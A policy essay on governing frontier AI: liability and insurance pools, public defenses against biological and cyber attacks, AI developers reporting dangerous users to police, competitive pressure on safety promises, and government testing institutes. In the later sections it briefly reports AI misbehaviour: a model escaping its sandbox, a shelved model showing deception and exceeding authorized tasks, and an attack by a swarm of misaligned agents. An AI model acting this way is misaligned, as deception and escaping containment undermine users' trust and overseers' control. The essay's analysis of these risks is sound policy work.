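Insurers have made dangerous technology safer before. Boilers exploded often in nineteenth-century America, and an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* in April 1865 killed more than 1,100 people. In 1866, businessmen and engineers in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold insurance and inspection together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves, and the company could refuse to cover an owner who would not make repairs.

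But owners did not have to buy insurance, and boilers kept exploding. After a 1905 explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, the state wrote its own boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private professional body, then formed a committee, which included an insurance engineer, to write a code that every state could use. The society published the code in 1915, and most states eventually made it law. Many also let insurers' inspectors do the inspections the law requires. Fire insurers similarly founded the association that writes many fire codes.

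Insurers supplied much of the knowledge behind boiler safety rules, and states made those rules compulsory. AI insurers would find it harder to gain such knowledge. Boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn the causes, each explosion did limited damage, and boilers failed independently of one another. The approach should therefore work much better for AI agents that delete files or leak data than for engineered pandemics.

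### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had a problem more like that of frontier AI, because a single accident could cost more than any insurer would cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry has to pay. At first the government promised $500 million on top of the private insurance then available. Congress later replaced most of that promise with a pool that reactor owners fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current arrangement for a large reactor:

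| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor. After a severe release of radiation, they must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Congress has extended the scheme to 2065.

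The Price-Anderson Act has compensated people quickly. After the accident at Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and no American accident has exhausted the act's first layer of insurance.

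A much worse accident would exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it shields owners from the cost of the worst accidents.

CSIS would like Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI. It cites a July 2026 industry report that suggested about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. A shared pool would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, because each would have to help pay for the others' accidents.

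Weil opposes the idea. He argues that officials know how to make reactors safe, so safety rules can prevent accidents even though the cap limits what owners would pay for them. Nobody can yet write rules that would make every future AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear as much of the risk as possible.

The earlier example supports him. Suppose five developers shared the cost of a $20 billion pool equally, and the law protected them from paying more. The developer with $100 billion could then lose at most $4 billion, apart from its insurance premiums. Its expected loss from the catastrophe, and therefore the most it would spend to prevent one, would fall from $100 million to $4 million. Reactor owners accept strict public licensing along with their cap, and a cap for AI developers would be very hard to justify without something equally strict. Congress could instead copy the compulsory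 insurance and shared pool but leave each developer liable for the rest of the harm it causes.

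## The case for public policing, defence and emergency response

Courts and insurers mostly deal with damage that has already happened. Somebody also has to catch the attacker, treat the sick and restore the water supply, and an AI developer can't do those things however careful it is. It can refuse to help a terrorist, but it can't arrest him, test a city's sewage for new viruses, order a hospital to patch its software, or read intercepted messages showing that a hostile government is planning an attack.

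Markets also supply too little of this kind of protection. An early warning of an epidemic helps everyone in the country, whether or not they paid for it, so a company running the warning system could not charge most of those who benefit. Economists call this kind of service a public good, and that is the usual reason for funding armies through taxes.

Supporters of developer control and supporters of licensing can both accept all of this. They disagree about how much of the danger public defenses can handle, and therefore about how strictly anyone needs to control the models.

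### Defenses against biological attack

The first half of Anthropic's June framework deals with developers, and the second half lists defenses for society as a whole. Anthropic wants work on these defenses to start now because stockpiles and surveillance systems take years to build.

Some of the measures would make a biological weapon harder to produce. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Makers of benchtop machines that print DNA would have the same duty. Many suppliers already screen voluntarily, but a customer turned away by one can try another that doesn't.

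Screening also has to keep up with AI. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft used AI tools to redesign toxic proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Anthropic wants suppliers to screen for "predicted" hazards as well as known ones, which should help.

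Other measures would detect an outbreak early. "Pathogen-agnostic" surveillance reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, to find anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. Unlike a test for influenza, which finds only influenza, it could pick up an engineered virus for which no test exists. Anthropic would add forensic teams to trace a pathogen to its source, so that a government could identify and punish the attacker.

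The remaining measures limit the damage. Governments would stockpile reusable respirators for the workers who keep hospitals and power stations running. Respirators work against any airborne pathogen, so officials can buy them before they know which pathogen will spread. Vaccines take longer, so Anthropic also wants factories that can switch quickly to making a new vaccine.

### Defenses against cyberattack

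Many of the easiest targets are small organizations with hardly any security staff, such as water utilities, school districts and rural electric cooperatives. Anthropic wants engineers sent to them at public expense. The engineers would mostly do basic work: listing the machines, installing missing patches and taking industrial equipment off the internet. The government would also keep a reserve of grid and water equipment that takes a long time to replace.

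National cybersecurity agencies help coordinate repairs when someone finds a flaw in widely used software. Anthropic proposes funding them to handle 10 to 100 times as many flaws as they do now, each in under seven days. An increase of that size is plausible, given that one Anthropic model found thousands of serious flaws by itself.

A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, so operators of critical infrastructure would face binding rules on how often they patch. A town's water utility would then have a new legal duty, partly because of a danger AI companies created, and many utilities would need help to meet it.

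Anthropic offers much less on defending against AI systems that escape their developers' control. It mentions ways to detect and shut down such systems, but says this work is less mature. The case for relying on public defenses is therefore much stronger when the attackers are humans using AI than when AI systems act on their own.

### Why open-weight models strengthen the case

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan set out much of the reasoning in an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, because the techniques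 are well known and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are at most a few months behind the best closed ones.

Once a dangerous ability is available in a downloadable model, no developer can reliably refuse a request, ban the user or check a log. DNA screening and patched software still work, because they don't depend on which model the attacker used. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if restrictions on models provide only a few months' delay, the urgent task is to prepare for their failure.

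They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is bad at. Restricting a few companies may need only a presidential order, and it is "morally satisfying" because the burden falls on those who create the risk.

This is a convincing argument for spending more on resilience, but a weaker one for relaxing controls on developers. If good defenses take years to build, removing controls first would leave people exposed until then. A few months' delay also gives defenders time to fix flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help in this way.

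The best historical evidence for this case comes from software. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and defenders have used these tools better than attackers have. But a software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, while vaccinating a country takes months, so cybersecurity is a poor guide to what would happen after a biological attack.

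### Who should pay

The obvious objection is that the public would pay for a risk that companies create for profit. Anthropic is vulnerable to this objection because it asks for funding for many programs without saying who should provide it. Kapoor and Narayanan even consider it an advantage of resilience that it "does not impose costs on AI companies".

General taxation suits measures that would be worth having even without AI, such as sewage monitoring and respirators, which protect people from natural epidemics. But if taxes also pay for protection against the extra danger from AI, developers can sell their products without paying for all the harm they make possible. Defenses against rare disasters are also easy to cut from a budget.

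A levy on developers would make them bear more of the cost. A 1% levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $1 billion a year, about 67 times CAISI's appropriation. The United States already has a similar arrangement for oil spills. A tax of nine cents a barrel goes into a fund that lets the Coast Guard start cleaning up at once and bill the company responsible later. A fund for AI emergencies could pay for an immediate response to an attack, then recover the money from a developer whose carelessness contributed to it.

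Levies have weaknesses too. Taxes on oil and chemical companies helped fund the cleanup of toxic waste sites until Congress let them lapse at the end of 1995. Congress did not restore them until 2021 and 2022, and taxpayers made up most of the shortfall. A levy on revenue would also miss a foreign developer that gives its model away. Thomas's levy on computing power, which he proposed to fund a private regulator, would cover some use of such models, because many people run downloaded models on rented American machines.

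Fees work best when a particular customer uses the service. DNA suppliers, for example, can add the cost of screening to their prices, so the laboratories that order DNA pay for it. Fees would fail for a rural water utility that needs help because it can't afford security.

The fairest arrangement is probably a mixture in which taxes pay for general protection against epidemics, buyers of DNA pay for screening, and a levy on developers covers the work that AI has added, such as handling many more software flaws. Paying the levy should not protect a developer from lawsuits, or it would limit liability as the nuclear industry's cap does.

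### How developers watch their users

Developers already do some work that looks like policing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes software that scans what people write to ChatGPT and flags possible threats. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversations and decide whether to ban the user. They pass the most worrying cases on for deeper investigation, and OpenAI tells the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

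Reporting a user to the police is a more serious decision than banning them, because it can bring armed officers to their home. A ban only takes away a product, and it may do little to protect the public because the user can open another account or download a model.

Some reports from AI developers to the authorities are easy to justify. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers it believes were sponsored by the Chinese state were using its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations. It banned the accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. Reports are harder to justify when a user writes about violence but may never act on it.

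American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. In the same period, governments made only 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' accounts, plus 28 emergency requests. The page gives no figure for reports to police about violence.

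### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia for content about violence. After human reviewers looked at the account, OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, five of them students at the local secondary school.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required before it reported an account. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would report the same account if it discovered it today. OpenAI discovered that the user had opened a second account only after the police had released the attacker's name.

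O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it may have begun before the shooting. If it did, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old rules. A company that lowers its reporting threshold should do this routinely.

By late September, OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits over the shooting in a federal court in California, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved, according to Jung (2026), a South Korean lawyer. No court has ruled on these claims, and OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case.

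One of the 38 suits comes from the province of British Columbia. It relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which the court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person a patient has threatened. But a therapist knows the patient and sees only a few dozen others, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met.

The province also wants to recover from OpenAI what it spent on policing, health care and a replacement school. Its suits against tobacco and opioid companies over public costs relied on laws written for that purpose, but its suit against OpenAI does not. A legislature that wants developers to pay for emergency response would do better to pass such a law before the next disaster.

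### The laws that followed

The Logic reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, asked for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The federal government's Bill C-34 doesn't go that far. The text published by the Parliament of Canada requires a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The company must tell a new regulator how often it contacts the police and what criteria, "if any", it uses to decide, so it could apparently comply by saying that it has none.

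The government could later add stricter measures by regulation. The bill could also be amended. It was still in committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to consider amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

American states have also focused on what the chatbot tells the user. Twelve have passed laws that make companion chatbots refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* notes that Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to threats against others. The EU already requires online hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of a likely crime that threatens someone's life, but it is unclear whether this rule covers private conversations with a chatbot.

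### What banks have to report

For decades, banks have had a duty to report their customers. Microsoft borrowed from banking rules in 2023 when it proposed requiring AI companies to know their "cloud", "customers" and "content" (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, 2026).

Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must monitor its customers' transactions. If it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime, it generally has 30 days to send a suspicious activity report to the Treasury, and it must not tell the customer. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report. The bank bears the cost of monitoring and reporting, but government investigators decide whether to pursue anyone.

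Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them about their reporting in 2017. That year they reviewed about 16 million alerts, filed 640,000 reports and spent $2.4 billion. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports.

That figure makes the system look more wasteful than it is, because investigators can search the reports years later without contacting the bank again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72% said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Banks know what each report costs them but rarely find out whether it helped an investigation.

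Still, banks have strong reasons to report too much. Suppose a report costs $500 to write, and a bank expects to pay a $1 million fine if it fails to report a transfer that turns out to be criminal. The bank saves money by reporting any transfer with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, that threshold falls to 1 in 20,000. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that higher fines can therefore leave investigators with more reports but less useful information. He suggested lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report.

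Lawful customers suffer too, because closing an account is often cheaper for a bank than monitoring it. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered a high risk for money laundering. Many of those customers had presumably done nothing wrong.

### A reporting duty for AI developers

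Dangerous users of a chatbot are probably much rarer than suspicious bank transfers, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that one in a million of a developer's 500 million users is planning an attack, and that the developer's software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then forward 90% of the real cases and dismiss 99% of the false alarms.

| | Planning an attack | Harmless |
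|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | About 500 million |
| Users the software flags | 450 | About 500,000 |
| Users the reviewers report | 405 | About 5,000 |

Only about one report in 13 would concern a real attacker, even though both the software and the reviewers are very accurate. If fear of fines made the reviewers dismiss only 90% of the false alarms, the police would receive about 50,000 reports on harmless people. The *Epoch Times* article on Bill C-34 warns of similar pressure in Canada, where fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

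Privacy is also a stronger objection here than in banking. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to keep their bank records from the government. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts. A court might well treat a law requiring developers to search every conversation as a warrantless police search. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University adds that reporting is a last resort that works only when harm is already imminent, and that lawmakers should pay more attention to how companies design chatbots.

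But leaving the choice entirely to developers also causes problems. Jung points out that a company that looks for dangerous users may face more liability than one that never looks, because it can no longer claim ignorance. A duty to report only what a company happens to find would likewise put a heavier burden on companies that look. Developers also have to weigh their users' privacy against the lives of strangers without guidance from any public body.

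A narrow duty to report would be better than either extreme. Once a human reviewer concludes that a user poses a credible risk of killing or seriously injuring someone, the developer should have to report the risk, even if the user has not named a target or a date. The report should go to a specialist public unit with mental health staff, which can decide whether to send the police. The law should protect reports made in good faith and punish developers for running a careless review system rather than for each case they miss. Developers should publish how many reports they make, and the public unit should tell them which reports proved useful so they can improve their criteria.

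## Can developers keep safety promises while they compete?

A duty to report dangerous users would cost a developer little business, but holding back a profitable model for six months could cost it a lot, especially if a rival released a similar one in the meantime. People who want developers to control releases expect them to hold back anyway when the danger is serious, while those who want a regulator with the power to stop a release expect companies to gradually weaken their promises as they compete.

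### Why two careful companies might both race

Suppose that companies A and B each choose whether to slow down for safety or continue at full speed. If they move at the same pace, each earns $10 billion a year. If only one continues, it takes $4 billion of the other's profit. Continuing also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both companies through lawsuits, lost trust or a government crackdown. Each company that continues therefore costs both of them $3 billion a year in expected losses. The numbers are illustrative:

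| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A earns $10 billion, B earns $10 billion | A earns $3 billion, B earns $11 billion |
| A continues | A earns $11 billion, B earns $3 billion | A earns $4 billion, B earns $4 billion |

Companies A and B would both rather slow down together, earning $10 billion each, than race and earn $4 billion each. But if only one slows, it earns $3 billion and the other earns $11 billion. Each company therefore earns more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that each company can slow its own pace but not the pace of the others.

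The table leaves out harm to the public, which would also gain from a joint slowdown but doesn't make any of the choices in this game.

### When the argument fails

The result depends on a company's $4 billion of business outweighing its $3 billion of risk. Heavier liability could reverse that. If a company's decision to continue cost it and its rival $5 billion each, both companies would do better to slow down, whatever the other did.

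A large lead has a similar effect. A company so far ahead that it would lose only $1 billion of business by slowing down should slow down by itself.

Reputation can also change the result. In this example, a company would slow down alone if its caution brought in more than $1 billion from customers, recruits or investors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that this pressure is stronger than people think. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but his claim is plausible for practices that recruits know and care about.

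Companies also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose A and B agree to slow down, and each will race forever if the other breaks the agreement. A company that breaks it gains $1 billion this year but loses $6 billion in every later year. The agreement should hold if, each year, both companies think there is at least a one-in-seven chance that the contest will last another year.

That condition is easy to meet, but it assumes A can see what B is doing, and most training happens in private. It also assumes there will be a later round. If one company's AI began to improve itself so fast that nobody could catch up, its rivals would have no chance to retaliate. Real agreements would also have to cover about five American developers and several Chinese ones.

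### Promises that companies weakened or missed

Anthropic made almost exactly this argument when it withdrew a safety promise in February 2026. Since 2023, its safety framework had committed it not to train or release a more dangerous model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The new version of the framework promised a delay only if Anthropic was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

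Kaplan's reasoning fits the payoff table, and he was candid about it. But a safety promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it when its rivals speed up.

Other promises were never fully kept. Sixteen companies eventually signed a set of voluntary commitments that the White House first announced in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven may have good security that they prefer not to describe, so the scores probably understate what companies do.

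In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the promises companies make in twelve safety frameworks (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

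The AI industry is young, so its low scores when measured against aviation are not surprising. But a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most of the twelve companies could have promised much more by copying practices that others had already adopted.

The wording of companies' safety frameworks also leaves them room to change course. Most use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and several measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. One careless release can therefore loosen the limits at every company that uses this comparison. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

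But some gaps look more like neglect than a result of competition. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Appointing a risk officer would hardly delay a release. A law could fix these gaps at little expense.

### Releases that OpenAI held back

The best evidence for self-restraint is that OpenAI, without an order from any official, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to a Reuters report of 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

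OpenAI had slowed down before. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

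So developers do sometimes give up revenue for safety, and the payoff table doesn't always predict what they will do. But the Astra decision was a fairly easy case, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and business customers would soon have noticed. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

OpenAI's pauses in training may have been less of a sacrifice than they seem, because chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers. In September, the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

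### Proposals to slow down together

In a statement signed in July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

Amodei took up the idea on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

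1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman promised the same for OpenAI, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought the details still needed work.

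Embedded evaluators would help each company learn whether its rivals were keeping their safety promises while training models in private. They would not change what a company gains by breaking its own promises and, like today's outside testers, they could not stop a release.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A joint slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage, which is a good reason not to let the leader design it, but this doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Anthropic also has a lot to lose from a long slowdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that the company made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years.

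On 30 November Amodei called for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic took these steps without waiting for its rivals. The steps are real but small, and Anthropic is near the front, where the theory predicts that a developer loses least by holding back.

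Altman and Brockman published their own plan the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. But the plan doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

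OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where it stood (Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

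In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. He objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, and perplexity doesn't reflect it.

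The objection seems to matter a good deal in practice. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models at the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If the same is true of the leading closed models, which is uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The cap would be more useful alongside other measures, such as the share of AI research that AI performs, which Anthropic proposes to track in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

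### Why competition law gets in the way

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one, even if everyone involved is sincere.

On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable (Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

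The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement, since praising a rival's essay is not a promise to do what it recommends. A detailed pact on training speeds would be much easier to challenge. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept a defense that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would have to make a very similar argument to defend a joint slowdown.

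Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Some senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The administration was also hostile, judging by the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

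Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than one might expect from the argument over a waiver.

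That is probably right for shared test methods and incident reports, but much less convincing for limits on speed. A business review letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so the subscribers could have brought their case anyway. Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the same limits individually, is legally safer but gives each company less assurance that the others will follow.

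A public rule would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law don't have to agree with one another. A supervised industry body with binding rules for competitors could also avoid most of it if Congress authorized such a body.

### Which safety functions are affected

Competition is most damaging when a safety decision weakens a developer's market position. It therefore mainly affects decisions about how much risk is acceptable, whether to authorise or stop a release, how fast to train new models and whether to use them internally. It also affects the writing of standards, because a company that writes its own can loosen them when a rival pulls ahead. In all these areas, somebody outside the race should set a minimum that applies to every developer.

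Competition is less likely to undermine promises to test models, monitor their use and report incidents. These measures cost money, but they rarely require a company to give up a product, and a developer can do them well even if its rivals don't. Competition could still tempt a company to rush its tests or interpret the results too favorably, so outsiders should check them, but developers could still do most of the work.

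The race between developers has little bearing on who should compensate victims or respond to emergencies, except that making developers pay for more of the harm would reduce what they gain by continuing to race.

An American limit would not bind developers in China, and the payoff table applies to countries as well as companies. Amodei says democracies can slow down only so far if they want to keep their lead. This limits how strict a national rule can be, but the leading American developers could still slow down somewhat without losing their lead to foreign developers.

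## Who has the knowledge to test a model and write the standards?

Outsiders can check a developer's tests only if they know enough to recognize a bad one. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers need biologists who know which steps are hard, engineers who can get the best out of the model, and secure computers to run it on. They also need the model itself, preferably in a version without the safeguards that make it refuse. Four kinds of institution have some of this:

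| | Access to models | Staff | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete, even during training | The most specialists, on the highest pay | They profit from a favorable result | Days or weeks |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Whatever the developer allows | Small expert teams | No model to sell, but they need the developer's consent | Weeks |
| Government institutes | By agreement with the developer | About 30 people at CAISI, more than 100 at UK AISI | No commercial stake, but politicians can interfere | Weeks, if access comes in time |
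| Standards bodies | None of their own | Volunteers, whose employers usually pay them | Depends on who sends the volunteers | Years |

Developers have the advantage over other testers in everything except independence, which is the main reason to have anyone else test a model. Governments also test models, which the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overlooks when it objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies choose.

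### The American and British institutes

CAISI and UK AISI do similar work with very different resources. (The Trump administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. AISI reports £66 million a year in funding, or about $89 million, and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer says AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has around 30 people.

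Counts of the models tested are rougher. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by June 2026. Longterm Wiki, summarizing AISI's review of 2025, reports that AISI tested more than 30 systems in two years. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a tester can evaluate the same system several times.

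A tester without enough money can miss a danger. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of its attempts, a tester who can afford only 10 attempts has a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1%.

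AISI's larger budget seems to have led to better results. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Transformer notes that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. The funding gap could also grow. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A bill in the House science committee would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million.

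CAISI has political problems as well. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and CAISI has had no permanent head since. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) responded to reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI didn't stop publishing entirely, since NIST lists later work, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

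By November the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would move there. Some people think this could bring CAISI more prominence and money, but it would also make it easier for the president's staff to soften or withhold findings that embarrass a favored company.

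Expertise in testing models doesn't guarantee influence over government decisions. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted it, but according to Transformer, the decision came from a struggle among presidential advisers in which the test results mattered little.

### Whose permission a tester needs

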